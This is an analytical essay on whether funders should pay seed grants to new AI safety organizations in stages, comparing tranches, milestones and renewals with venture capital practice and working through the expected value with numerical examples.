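# Paying and renewing seed grants to new AI safety organizations in stages

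## What a staged grant is and the forms it takes

A staged grant is a grant that a funder pays in parts, usually reviewing the organization's work between payments. Venture capitalists and some public research agencies finance young companies in much the same way. For a philanthropist, the question of whether to stage a grant is most pressing with a seed grant, the first substantial grant to a new organization, which usually covers its first year or two. At that point the funder has little to judge by except a plan and a handful of people.

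The amount of money affected by this choice has grown quickly in AI safety, the field that works to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, opened its first public call for founders in 2026. Its *About Project Tailwind* justifies the call by comparing AI with aviation, which has incident investigators, and medicine, which has trial regulators. It argues that AI had nothing like them until recently and that somebody has to found the missing institutions.

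### New organizations and their first money

Most new AI safety organizations start very small. Catalyze, an incubator for such organizations, introduced eleven from its London programme of winter 2024/25. Most named a single founder, and several had not yet decided whether to be a charity or a company. Anchor Research wanted $50,000 to $200,000 to study how AI agents behave when they run for days or weeks. Lyra Research wanted $100,000 for six months, mostly to run AI models that would do safety research. More Light, which protects whistleblowers at AI companies, estimated that its first year would cost about $700,000, including an emergency fund for them. TamperSec, which builds a tamper-detecting box for AI hardware, could use up to $1.5 million for engineers and product development.

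The first payment covers salaries and computing while the founders and the funder find out whether the idea works. EA Funds' *Grantmaking approach* gives this as a reason to make seed grants, because a small one can keep an unproven organization going long enough for grantmakers to learn whether to invest more.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest AI safety funder. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimates that it gave about $400 million across 226 grants in 2025 and may give $1 billion in 2026, though many of the bulletin's estimates are best guesses from public information. The bulletin lists $35 million and 89 grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, and $6 million and 234 grants for Manifund, a platform that gives budgets to individual "regrantors" to distribute as they see fit. The average grant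 is therefore about $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving, $390,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $26,000 at Manifund. Governments also fund this work. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a public body with its own payment terms, runs the Alignment Project, which has announced its first 60 grants and £27 million in total support for alignment research.

A new organization is often funded by several of these sources at once. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, launched in 2023 with eight people and about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* records another $335,000 from its regrantors later that year. Timaeus, a research group, started in summer 2023 on $143,000 from four regrantors. When grants are paid in stages, an organization with a single funder may not survive a late payment that one with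 three funders could.

### Five ways to pay the same $1.2 million

Suppose a new research nonprofit needs $1.2 million for 24 months, or $50,000 a month. That would pay for perhaps five people and their computing. A funder that has decided to back it could pay in any of these ways:

| Arrangement | Paid at the start | Paid later | Promised on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full payment at the start | $1.2 million | Nothing | $1.2 million |
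| Tranches on fixed dates | $300,000 | $300,000 at months 6, 12 and 18 | $1.2 million |
| Tranches on milestones | $600,000 | $300,000 at month 12 and again at month 18, each on a condition | $600,000, and $600,000 more on the conditions |
| Short grant with possible renewal | $600,000 | Perhaps $600,000 at month 12 | $600,000 |
| Phased competition | $200,000 | $1 million at month 6, if the organization wins | $200,000 and a chance at $1 million |

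If the funder pays the full grant upfront, the nonprofit starts with 24 months of runway (the number of months it can operate on the money it holds). It can offer a researcher a two-year contract and know it can honour it. The funder may still ask for check-ins, which are progress reports or conversations that do not by themselves decide a payment, but it has no further payments to withhold. Unless the agreement includes a clawback, a right to recover money already paid, the funder's only remaining decision is whether to make another grant.

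A tranche is one part of a grant that the funder has already committed. When tranches fall on fixed dates, the funder pays each one without making a new decision. If a two-year grant is paid every six months, for example, the nonprofit can plan for two years but never holds more than six months' money. The funder keeps its cash longer and loses less if the organization folds early, but it gains no say over the research.

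Tranches on milestones are paid only if the nonprofit reaches a milestone, which is an event or result, named in advance, that a payment or a review depends on. In this example, the agreement might require two research hires and a public set of tests for deceptive behaviour in AI models by month 12. If the nonprofit delivers both, the funder owes the $300,000, even if it no longer wants to support work on deception. If the nonprofit fails, it runs out of money that same month and is unlikely to survive long enough to attempt the month-18 milestone. If the founders think they have an 80% chance of meeting each milestone, their chance of receiving the full $1.2 million is 64% by that estimate.

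The largest public example in AI safety is recent. Resolution, a new organization for alignment research with which Timaeus has since merged, won $160 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of that is a base and $52 million depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". About a third of the grant is thus conditional, and Coefficient Giving is for now the only funder. What is interesting is the kind of condition. Neither hiring nor a need for computing power shows that the research is any good. They show that the organization has grown enough to spend the money, which is a much easier thing to check. (The announcement gives no headcount or deadline, so an outsider cannot tell how much discretion Coefficient Giving has kept.)

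A short grant with possible renewal may involve similar payments to a staged grant, but the funder has not committed to anything beyond the first grant. A renewal is a new grant to an existing grantee, with no amount or terms fixed in advance. At month 12, the funder can offer $600,000, $200,000, or nothing, and it can decline to renew even if it finds no fault with the work. It can also offer far more, as Open Philanthropy did when it renewed its support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older safety research group.

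Coefficient Giving largely follows this pattern in its call for founders. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three sizes of grant. "Pre-seed" grants are $200,000 to $2 million over 9 to 18 months, usually for research or planning to develop the idea and build a team. "Seed" grants are $2 million to $20 million over 18 to 36 months, and "scale" grants start at $20 million. Founders move up by applying again whenever they are ready, for instance three months into a pre-seed grant, so they can advance faster than they could with tranches tied to fixed review dates. However, receiving a pre-seed grant does not entitle a founder to a seed grant.

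In a phased competition, the funder pays several organizations a small sum each and later gives a large one to the best of them. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has used a two-phase award of this kind in AI safety. The winner gets the $1.2 million shown in the table. If five organizations enter on equal terms, each can expect $200,000 plus a one-in-five chance of $1 million, or $400,000 on average, and the funder spends $2 million in all. The extra $800,000 pays for six months' work by four teams that must then find other money. Whether that money is wasted depends on how much the funder learns by comparing the teams. The funder promises the losing teams only that it will judge the second phase by the rules it announced.

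Some payments don't fit neatly into any of these forms. Oliver Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes a platform on which many donors fund projects together in rounds three months apart. A project that can't wait for the next round may get, say, $10,000 immediately from an individual who holds a budget for this purpose. If the next round grants the project $100,000, the first $10,000 repays that individual's budget and the project receives the other $90,000. If the round grants it nothing, the budget takes the loss, though the donors may cover part of it if the project came close to being funded. For the project, this is a very short grant with a possible renewal, and someone else bears the risk of a refusal.

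### What a promise is worth

A promised tranche is different from a likely renewal, even when the funder is friendly and the work is going well. The difference matters when the funder's circumstances change, which in AI safety could happen abruptly. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading AI companies lose something like 80% of their valuation or revenue within two years. One commenter got an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving, have much of their wealth tied to AI.

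If the crash comes in month 11, the nonprofit's position depends on the form of its grant, even if its research is the same in every case. If it took full payment, it has more than a year's money in the bank. With fixed-date tranches, it has a claim on $600,000, which it can collect as long as the funder can pay. With milestone tranches, it has the same claim if it meets the milestones. With a short grant, it has one month's money left, and the funder owes it nothing more and is probably cutting its own budget.

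A short grant can still be a reasonable offer. A funder that promises less to each organization can start more of them, and can move its money as it learns more. But founders who hire staff because they expect a renewal take a risk that is not stated in the grant agreement.

### Milestones that bind and milestones that inform

A milestone in a grant agreement can be binding or informing. If it is binding, the funder pays only if the organization achieves the result. An informing milestone gives the funder and the organization something to compare the year's work with, but someone still has to judge whether to pay.

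The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit with hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, uses milestones both as conditions for payment and to track progress. Under its *Guidelines and Policies* (2025), a grantee typically receives one lump sum. For larger projects over several years, the institute may instead pay in tranches, each contingent on the grantee completing and reporting the previous milestones. Every grantee also reports twice a year, comparing its progress with the milestones agreed at the start. If an organization already has all its money, missing a milestone has no direct consequence, though it may well affect how the institute views a later application.

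Foresight Institute has worded the condition in several ways. The same guidelines also make tranches depend on "using the grant funds wisely", and the page for its *Secure AI Grant* made later payments on longer or larger grants "contingent on progress". It is usually easier for a funder and a grantee to agree on whether a well-written milestone was completed than on whether money was used wisely or progress was sufficient. If the funder may withhold a tranche because progress disappoints it, the tranche is much closer to a renewal, even if the agreement doesn't call it one.

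The terms of Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a call that closed on 31 October 2026, still include the wording about completed milestones, but grants there typically run from $30,000 to $100,000, so most grantees presumably get a lump sum. The 2025 programme gave away $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year. A $1.2 million grant would have taken about a quarter of that, which is one reason for a small funder to want to pay it in stages.

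Binding and informing milestones fail in different ways. Suppose the nonprofit that must release a public set of tests by month 12 discovers in month 9 that its whole approach cannot work, and writes up why. That may be the most useful thing it could have done, but it will still miss a binding milestone. Unless the funder waives the condition, the result is a false stop, in which an organization that would have done valuable work loses its funding. If the nonprofit instead releases poor tests on time, the funder still owes the money and makes a false pass, in which it keeps paying for work that will not be valuable. An informing milestone lets a sensible reviewer avoid both mistakes, but it also lets a careless or biased reviewer make either one, and it gives the founders no firm grounds for complaint.

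A funder considering a staged seed grant therefore has three questions to settle. The first is whether staging is worth the time each review takes from founders and grantmakers. Grantmakers' time is scarce. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, estimates that philanthropists hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars in the next several years, with only a tiny number of advisers able to vet where it goes. The second question is what should count as progress in a field where a good result may take years to recognize. The third is how staging affects the research once researchers know which results will release the next payment.

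## Deciding whether to stage a first grant

A funder that holds back half of a seed grant until after a review keeps the option to stop funding. But the review takes time and sometimes leads the funder to stop funding an organization it should have kept funding. Economists who study venture capital have worked out when the option is worth these drawbacks, and most of their reasoning applies to grants.

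### What an early test is worth

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, imagine a startup that needs $11 million. It has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing, so its expected value is $10 million. An investor who has to pay everything at once would lose $1 million on average and should refuse.

Now suppose the founders can run an experiment first, with a 10% chance of a good result. The startup's chance of success is 10% if the result is good and zero if it is bad. The overall chance is still 1%, but the investor now pays the $11 million only after a good result, when the startup is worth $100 million on average. A 10% chance of an $89 million profit is worth $8.9 million, so the investor should be willing to pay up to that much for the experiment. Testing first can therefore make a project worth starting even if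 it isn't worth funding outright.

Investors need such tests because they are bad at predicting which startups will succeed. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) reports a correlation of only 0.1 between the scores that partners at one successful venture capital firm gave startups when they first invested and the eventual returns. The correlation might have been higher if the data had included startups the firm turned down. Among American startups that first raised venture capital between 1985 and 2009, about 55% lost money for their investors, while 6% produced about half of the gross returns. Grantmakers are presumably no better at predicting which new organizations will succeed.

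In the $11 million example, however, a bad result proves that the startup was hopeless, so the investor never abandons one that would have succeeded. Twelve months of work by a new research group will rarely be as conclusive. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf allow for weaker tests in their formal model, and point out that a test wastes money if the investor would go ahead whatever the result. Grantmakers can make a worse mistake than wasting money if they act on a bad result that they should have ignored.

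### The gain over paying in full

Take again the nonprofit that needs $1.2 million for 24 months. The funder can pay all of it now, or pay $600,000 now and decide on the other $600,000 at month 12. Suppose that the organization is either good or weak, and that the funder doesn't know which. The calculation needs six quantities:

- p is the chance that the organization is good.
- V is the value of a good organization's work if it finishes.
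- T is the second payment.
- s is the chance that a good organization passes the review.
- f is the chance that a weak organization passes the review.
- K is the cost of the review, including any delay.

Compared with full payment, a review changes the outcome only if the organization fails it. With probability (1 − p)(1 − f), the funder stops a weak organization and saves T. With probability p(1 − s), it stops a good one, which saves T but loses V, for a net loss of V − T. The first payment drops out because the funder makes it either way. The gain from staging is therefore:

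(1 − p)(1 − f)T − p(1 − s)(V − T) − K

Suppose p is 40% and V is $4 million. Full payment is then worth 0.4 × $4 million − $1.2 million, or $400,000. The table shows how much four kinds of review would raise or lower that value, before subtracting K.

| Review | Good organizations that pass (s) | Weak organizations that pass (f) | Average saving | Average loss | Gain before K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
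| Perfect | 100% | 0% | $360,000 | $0 | $360,000 |
| Good | 90% | 30% | $252,000 | $136,000 | $116,000 |
| Lenient | 99% | 70% | $108,000 | $14,000 | $94,000 |
| Noisy | 70% | 50% | $180,000 | $408,000 | −$228,000 |

The noisy review is informative because good organizations pass it more often than weak ones, but a funder that acts on it loses more than half the value of the grant. If the review is free and 30% of weak organizations pass, staging is worthwhile only if more than about 81.5% of good organizations pass.

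By month 12 the first payment has been spent, so the funder should stop only if the chance that the organization is good has fallen below T/V, which here is 15%. An organization that fails the good review has about a 9% chance of being good, so the funder should stop. An organization that fails the noisy review still has a 29% chance, and another $600,000 would buy work worth $1.14 million on average. The funder should therefore pay whether the organization passes or fails the noisy review, so there is no point in holding it.

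One of the formula's strong assumptions is that a stopped organization yields nothing. Its first year may have produced something useful, or another funder may step in. In *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022), Linch Zhang, a part-time manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote that if one grantmaker doesn't approve the best grants, another probably will. If other funders rescued half of the good organizations that fail the noisy review, the review's loss would shrink from $228,000 to $24,000. I'd be careful about relying on this, because it is hard for a new organization to attract other funders when its main one has just dropped it.

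Another assumption is that a saved dollar is worth a dollar elsewhere. That is reasonable for a small fund that turns away good applicants for lack of money, but more doubtful for Coefficient Giving, whose *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) names staff time as the main limit on its impact. If a funder has plenty of money but too few staff to give it away, a withheld payment may sit unused for a long time. If a saved dollar is worth only 50 cents, even the good review loses $22,000.

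The formula also leaves out any harm that weak organizations do, which favours full payment. Suppose a weak organization would do $1 million of damage in its second year, for instance by publishing a technique that makes AI systems more dangerous. In that case, stopping it saves $1.6 million, and even the noisy review gains $72,000.

### Why false stops cost so much

In the example, a false stop loses $3.4 million and a correct stop saves $600,000, so the funder needs almost six correct stops to make up for one false stop. That number rises as good organizations become more valuable, because V has no upper limit while the saving can never exceed the second payment.

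Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, argues in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026) that most of a grantmaker's value comes from projects many times better than the funder's bar, the level at which a grant is just worth making. Moving $1 million from a project at the bar to one ten times as good creates $9 million of value, while keeping $1 million from a project half as good as the bar saves $500,000. Stein-Perlman says that many of the post's points come from reasoning rather than experience, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute. If the $1.2 million nonprofit were ten times as good as the bar, its work would be worth $12 million, and one false stop would cancel out nineteen correct ones.

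Venture capitalists stage their investments even though their returns are similarly lopsided, so lopsided returns alone are not an argument against staging. The value of staging depends on whether the rare, very valuable organizations pass the review, which an average pass rate can hide. Suppose that out of ten organizations, six are weak, three are worth $2 million each and one is worth $10 million. The four good ones are worth $4 million on average, as before. If the three modest ones always pass but the exceptional one passes only 60% of the time because its work is unusual, the average pass rate for good organizations is still 90%. With 30% of weak organizations passing, the funder saves an average of $2.52 million by stopping weak ones and loses an average of $3.76 million by sometimes stopping the exceptional one. Staging now loses $124,000 per organization, whereas it gained $116,000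 in the earlier example with the same average pass rate.

This is why the lenient review in the table does so well. It catches only three weak organizations in ten, but almost never stops a good one. A funder could run a similar review by asking whether the organization still has its key staff and is still doing serious research, and paying unless the answer is clearly no. This would also take much less time.

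### What goes into K

The most obvious drawback of staging is the time it takes the grantmaker. Someone has to read the report, talk to the founders and perhaps consult an outside expert, and one fund manager has guessed that adding payout criteria could double the time needed to evaluate a grant. Zhang warns that more investigation rarely changes a funding decision, and that the same hours could go into finding better projects or advising the strongest grantees. But Zhang was writing about applications. A year of the organization's work provides new evidence, so reviewing it may teach a grantmaker more than another week with the same proposal would.

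Founders also spend time on reviews, and at a five-person nonprofit they are usually the most productive researchers. If the nonprofit spends $50,000 a month, two weeks of work by two of its five people costs about $10,000 in salaries and computing. The research they would otherwise have done is probably worth more than that.

Staging can do harm even if the organization passes easily. A researcher with an offer from an AI company may turn down a nonprofit that can promise only a few months' salary. If the nonprofit hires a weaker candidate and its work loses 5% of its value, the loss is $200,000 whenever a good organization passes, or $72,000 on average. Founders may stay away too, since Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf note that some entrepreneurs refuse money from investors with a reputation for stopping early. They also note that investors who commit to not shutting projects down tend to choose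 safer ones to begin with. An AI safety funder that always pays in full might become more cautious about whom it backs.

Staging can also lose months if a decision comes late or the founders postpone hiring until they have it. If a good organization's value builds up evenly over 24 months, each month is worth about $167,000. One lost month costs the funder $60,000 on average, after allowing for organizations that are weak or fail. Two lost months cancel the whole gain from the good review.

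The funder may also be unable or unwilling to pay at month 12 for reasons unrelated to the work. Venture capitalists call this financing risk, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf show that it has the same effect as making the test less informative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the funder's priorities change by then and it renews nobody. The share of good organizations that get the second payment falls from 90% to 81%, the share of weak ones from 30% to 27%, and the gain from the good review from $116,000 to about $4,000. Giving more money upfront removes the risk but also gives up the option to stop. In separate work on financing risk, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf find that this tradeoff is most severe for the most innovative ventures, because their options are the most valuable. A committed tranche avoids part of the risk.

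### Delay when AI may advance quickly

A lost month matters more if there may be few useful months left. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A nonprofit that received its first payment in January 2027 would reach its month-12 review just as 2027 ended.

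Forecasts like these can change quickly. Less than three months earlier, the group's most bullish forecaster had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions ranging from alignment researcher Paul Christiano's warning that an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months to considerable scepticism. A funder can still give the short forecasts some weight without being sure of them. If the nonprofit's work will be useful for only 18 months and is worth the same in total, each good month is worth $222,000, and losing a month costs $80,000 on average instead of $60,000.

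Coefficient Giving argues that money now is worth more than money in two years, because organizations need time to hire and expand. *We need unhobbled donors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that organizations may need years to earn the trust of policymakers and AI labs, and that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. These are good reasons to start organizations soon, but a staged grant can start one just as soon as a full grant. Staging causes delay later, when the review is slow or founders don't dare to hire.

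Staging may even get an organization started sooner. Twelve days after first talking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help him establish an institute. A funder might reasonably want more time before committing several years' budget. If a smaller first commitment brings the start forward by two months, it can make up for a month lost at the review.

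Fast progress also makes the option to stop more valuable in one respect, because advances in AI may make even a good organization's plan obsolete by month 12. A funder who had staged the grant could then withhold the second payment. This is an advantage over a full grant only if the full grant would not have let the founders switch to something more useful.

### Small grants, repeated

An earlier review lets the funder hold back more money, but it may be less accurate because new organizations spend much of their first six months hiring. Suppose the nonprofit gets $300,000 for six months and the remaining $900,000 depends on the review. If this review is as accurate as the good one at month 12, staging gains $254,000 before subtracting K, more than twice the gain from the month 12 review. If only 80% of good organizations pass the earlier review and 40% of weak ones do, the gain falls to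 $76,000, which is less than the funder would gain by waiting until month 12.

Small first grants make the most sense when a cheap experiment can settle an important question. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post wrote that $5,000 or $10,000 to test an idea or help someone write a paper can have as much expected impact as a marginal $200,000 elsewhere. Stein-Perlman agreed that small opportunities can be great, and suggested funding every one that seems great, is within the funder's scope and is hard to imagine regretting. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a new public funding platform, makes a similar case for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. The platform aims to decide on these grants within weeks, while big funders take months.

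The usual objection to staging is that each extra application takes time from both applicant and funder. Someone who needs money for a pilot, then for computing, then for an assistant could ask for all three at once. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Ryan Carey asked whether funders should offer people with strong track records grants of two to five years, so that they would spend less time applying and evaluators would spend less time reading applications. Carey's impression was that even highly capable people usually got about 12 months of funding. But a funder that commits three years' money to one researcher can't give it to a better newcomer in the second year.

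The funder can resolve part of this disagreement by making several payments on a single application. The applicant can describe the pilot and the larger project together, and the funder can evaluate them once, pay for the pilot and agree on what result would release the rest of the money. This works less well when the pilot might change the plan entirely, since the funder would then have to evaluate a new project anyway.

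Funders that rely on small first grants are also likely to fund different kinds of projects. In *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) found that as startups became cheaper to launch, investors gave small sums to more startups and abandoned more of them. Investment shifted towards innovations that could be tested quickly and cheaply, and away from complex technologies, whose first experiments cost more and reveal less. In AI safety, small first grants could similarly favour a new benchmark over a theoretical programme that has no results to show for two years.

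### When each choice makes sense

The best choice depends heavily on the funder's initial confidence in the organization. With the good review, two payments of $600,000 and no review costs, the funder in the example should refuse the grant if the chance that the organization is good is below about 24%, stage it between 24% and 55%, and pay in full above 55%. If the review costs $100,000, staging is best only between 27% and 42%. With the noisy review, staging is never best, and the funder should either pay in full or refuse.

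Full payment therefore makes sense when the founders have a strong record, when a reviewer can't judge the research within a year, or when good candidates will take the jobs only if the salary is secure. It also suits a funder that is short of staff rather than money. Staging makes more sense when the first year's work can resolve serious doubts the funder has, when most of the cost comes after the review, or when a weak organization could do harm. If the funder mainly fears that the organization will fall apart, a lenient review may be enough.

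Very small grants are rarely worth staging. For a $50,000 grant with everything else scaled in proportion, the good review would gain less than $5,000 before costs, and a few days of the founders' and grantmaker's time could easily cost that much.

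## What venture capital tranching offers a grantmaker

Venture capitalists have long staged their investments, and economists have studied hundreds of their contracts. Most business historians trace the industry to 1946, when the Harvard professor Georges Doriot formed a company in Boston to back young businesses (Lerner and Nanda 2020, *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*), and Doriot was already paying in stages. How much a grantmaker can learn from this practice depends on whether it works without an investor's other tools, such as shares and a board seat.

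### Rounds and tranches

An investor can fund a startup in stages through separate financing rounds. The startup sells some shares now and more in a year or two, at a newly negotiated price. The investor can also split one round into tranches. The investor then commits the whole sum at a fixed share price at the start, but pays part of the money only when the startup meets a condition.

Suppose a startup's founders hold 8 million shares and an investor is willing to put in $4 million over a year. In a tranched round, the investor might agree to buy 4 million shares at $1 each, half now and half in 12 months if the company reaches its milestones. If it does, the investor ends up with a third of the company. With separate rounds, the investor buys 2 million shares now and the share price for the next $2 million is set later. If the company does well and the price rises to $2, the investor ends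 up with 27%. If it does badly and the price falls to 50 cents, the investor can either put in the $2 million and end up with 43%, or decline to invest more.

The tranched deal therefore lets the investor buy into a successful company at last year's price. Founders have reason to dislike this, and some investors dislike tranches too. AVC's *Milestone Based Investing*, a post on a venture investing blog, calls it "nutty" to fix an early company's main goals in advance, since the best entrepreneurs keep changing course. It recommends smaller and more frequent rounds, each at a newly negotiated price.

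Separate venture capital rounds resemble short grants with possible renewal, and tranches within a round resemble grant payments tied to milestones. An important difference is that a grant has no price to renegotiate.

### What investors put in their contracts

Venture capitalists usually invest in separate rounds. In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, Gompers (1995) used a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies to study how often investors check on a company by making it return for more money. Investors checked more often in industries with few tangible assets, high research spending, and market values far above book value. If a research team fails, its investors have no building to sell, as they would with a factory, and they also find it harder to see what the team is doing.

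A new AI safety organization owns little besides laptops, so a funder following this pattern should check on it often. But the evidence for the pattern is mixed. Kaplan and Strömberg (2003) found no significant relationship between the same industry measures and the time between rounds, possibly because their sample was smaller.

That study, *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, is the best source on tranches. Kaplan and Strömberg collected the contracts for 213 investments in 119 companies by 14 venture capital firms, nearly all from the 1990s. The investors released some of the committed money on conditions in 14.6% of all rounds. They did so in 20 of the 98 rounds in which a company raised venture capital for the first time (20.4%) and in 11 of the 115 later rounds (9.6%), so they used tranches about twice as often in first rounds, when they knew a company least.

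| Condition for releasing committed money | All rounds | First rounds | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial results | 4.2% | 7.1% | Reaching projected revenue |
| Non-financial results | 3.3% | 5.1% | Completing clinical tests, gaining a patent |
| Actions | 8.9% | 12.2% | Hiring a chief executive, starting a new facility |
| Any condition | 14.6% | 20.4% | |

The rows overlap because some contracts had several kinds of condition. Actions were the most common kind, even though investors ultimately care about profits. An investor can easily verify that a company has hired a chief executive, and the company can make the hire within a year. The hiring condition in Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution belongs in the row for actions.

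About 55% of the contracts' conditions, excluding those that only required founders to stay, had a stated time horizon, typically 12 to 18 months from the first payment. The amounts held back varied widely. In the median round, investors committed $4.5 million and paid $3.6 million at closing, but in two rounds they paid only 5% upfront.

Kaplan and Strömberg had a relationship with these 14 firms, which were probably better than average. The contracts are also more than 25 years old, but investors still use tranches. In October 2025 the National Venture Capital Association, the American trade body, added them to its model stock purchase agreement. In *Milestone Money*, Kapen takes this as a sign of how common milestone-based investments have become.

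### Which doubts a milestone can settle

Investors use tranches and rounds to address different concerns. *Characteristics, Contracts, and Actions* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2002) examines internal memos in which 11 venture capital firms assessed 67 companies. When the investors had doubts about something inside the company, such as the quality of its managers, they made more of the money conditional on milestones. When they had doubts about something outside it, such as competitors or market size, they tended instead to shorten the time until the next round.

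A grantmaker could divide its doubts in the same way. If it isn't sure that two researchers can recruit and run a team, it can make a tranche conditional on the first hires. But if it isn't sure that anyone will still need the research in a year, nothing the organization achieves will settle the question, so it can make a short grant and reassess the need before deciding whether to renew.

For complicated ventures, where the memos stressed risks in the company's technology or strategy, investors relied less on explicit targets in setting the founders' pay and more on vesting, in which founders earn their shares by staying at the company. The link with targets weakened once Kaplan and Strömberg allowed for differences between industries and investors. One explanation for the shift is that a target can lead founders to neglect the parts of their job it doesn't measure. A nonprofit's founders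 have no shares to earn, but a funder can do something similar by continuing to pay as long as the key researchers stay and keep working seriously. This is close to the lenient review that did well in the earlier calculation.

### Why drug companies get tranches

Tranches are most common in drug development. Cooley's *Q3 2026 Venture Financing Report* (2026), from a law firm that handles many such deals, reports that 31.7% of life sciences financings included tranches. Cooley's *Q2 2026 Venture Financing Report* (2026) gave 29.6% for the second quarter and 28.1% for the first. The rise means little because the latest figure covers only 41 deals, so one deal more or less would move it by over two percentage points. About 30% is a reasonable estimate for the year.

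A drug company usually has to test a compound in animals, then check its safety in a small number of people, then run larger trials to find out whether it works. The order is known in advance, the later trials cost far more than the early ones, and founders can't easily make the result of a well-run trial look better than it is. An investor can therefore name the next important result in the contract and hold back the money for the expensive step until the company achieves that result.

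Few startups follow a route as predictable as a drug trial. Mondaq's *Milestone Financing*, a lawyer's warning to founders, argues that milestones are useful on routes that are "well marked and durable". The lawyer, with almost 35 years around startups, couldn't recall the last one that had followed such a route. AI safety research is usually more like those startups than like a drug trial. A group studying one kind of deceptive behaviour may find after six months that a different kind matters more. There is also no agreed sequence of tests that takes an idea from first experiment to accepted safeguard. A safety organization that builds hardware, with a prototype to test before manufacturing starts, is a better candidate for tranches than one that does open-ended research.

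### When the founder controls the effort

Contracts show what investors do but not whether it works well. *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard, and Learning* (Bergemann and Hege, 1997) approaches that question with a model in which the investor and the founder are both learning whether a project can succeed, but only the founder knows how the money is used.

Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or hopeless. If it is good, each quarterly payment of $200,000 has a 20% chance of producing a success worth $5 million. If it is hopeless, it never succeeds. Each quarter without success lowers the chance that the project is good, from 50% to 44%, then to 39%, and so on. A payment is worth making as long as this chance is at least 20%, because 20% of 20% of $5 million is $200,000. The investor should therefore stop after seven payments without a success.

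The founder, however, could pocket a payment or not work hard, and the investor couldn't tell. Honest work is worthwhile to the founder only if their expected share of the prize is at least $200,000 each quarter. The investor must also expect to get $200,000 back. If they negotiate a new contract every quarter, the expected prize has to cover both amounts, which requires a 40% chance that the project is good. After two failures the chance is 39%, so funding stops. The project's overall chance of success is then only 18%, when seven payments would have made it 40%.

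In general, suppose that R is the value of success and c is the payment divided by the chance of success it gives a good project. Funding should stop when the chance that the project is good falls below c/R. With short contracts, it stops earlier, at 2c/R.

A longer contract helps because the investor can take a larger share of an early success and accept a loss on the later payments. But it also gives the founder a reason to delay the work. If the founder pockets this quarter's money, the investor sees no success and becomes more pessimistic, while the founder knows the project is as promising as before because nobody has tested it. The more money the investor has promised for later, the more tempting this is, and the larger the share the founder must get for working now. Even the best long contract may therefore end too soon.

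Bergemann and Hege later modeled funding without long-term commitments in *The Financing of Innovation* (2001). They found that funding stops too early whether or not the investor can see what the founder does, but that both sides can do better when the investor can't. An investor who sees that the founder wasted a payment knows that the project is still promising, and so can't credibly refuse to fund it again. An investor who can't see this grows more pessimistic with every failure and will stop by a predictable date.

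Staging looks better if the project has intermediate results. Bergemann and Hege argue, though without a full proof, that paying for one such result at a time is then the best arrangement, because the founder can't get the later money by waiting. Renewing a research group every six months, regardless of when its experiments finish, is closer to renegotiating every quarter with no new results to review than to this kind of staging.

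The 2001 paper extends the problem to research foundations, which also have to decide when to renew a grant and when to give up. But the threshold doubles in the model because two parties each need a share of the prize. A grantmaker doesn't need one, and neither do the founders of a safety nonprofit if they want the research to succeed for its own sake. Some conflict remains, since founders want to keep their jobs and may believe in a project for longer than they should, but it is probably much weaker than in the model.

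For the same reason, grantmakers should be wary of the model's result that the founder should get nothing if the project fails. In the model, an honest founder learns of a failure at the same moment as the investor. But a researcher may know months before the funder that an approach isn't working, and is more likely to say so if doing so doesn't immediately end everyone's salary.

### How foundations borrowed the idea

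In 1997 Christine Letts, William Ryan and Allen Grossman published *Virtuous Capital* in the Harvard Business Review, urging foundations to learn from venture capitalists. *If Pigs Had Wings*, an early reply by Sievers, says that people passed the article around foundation offices and boardrooms, and that some funders redirected money because of it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Venturing a Bet on Giving* called *Virtuous Capital* the movement's manifesto.

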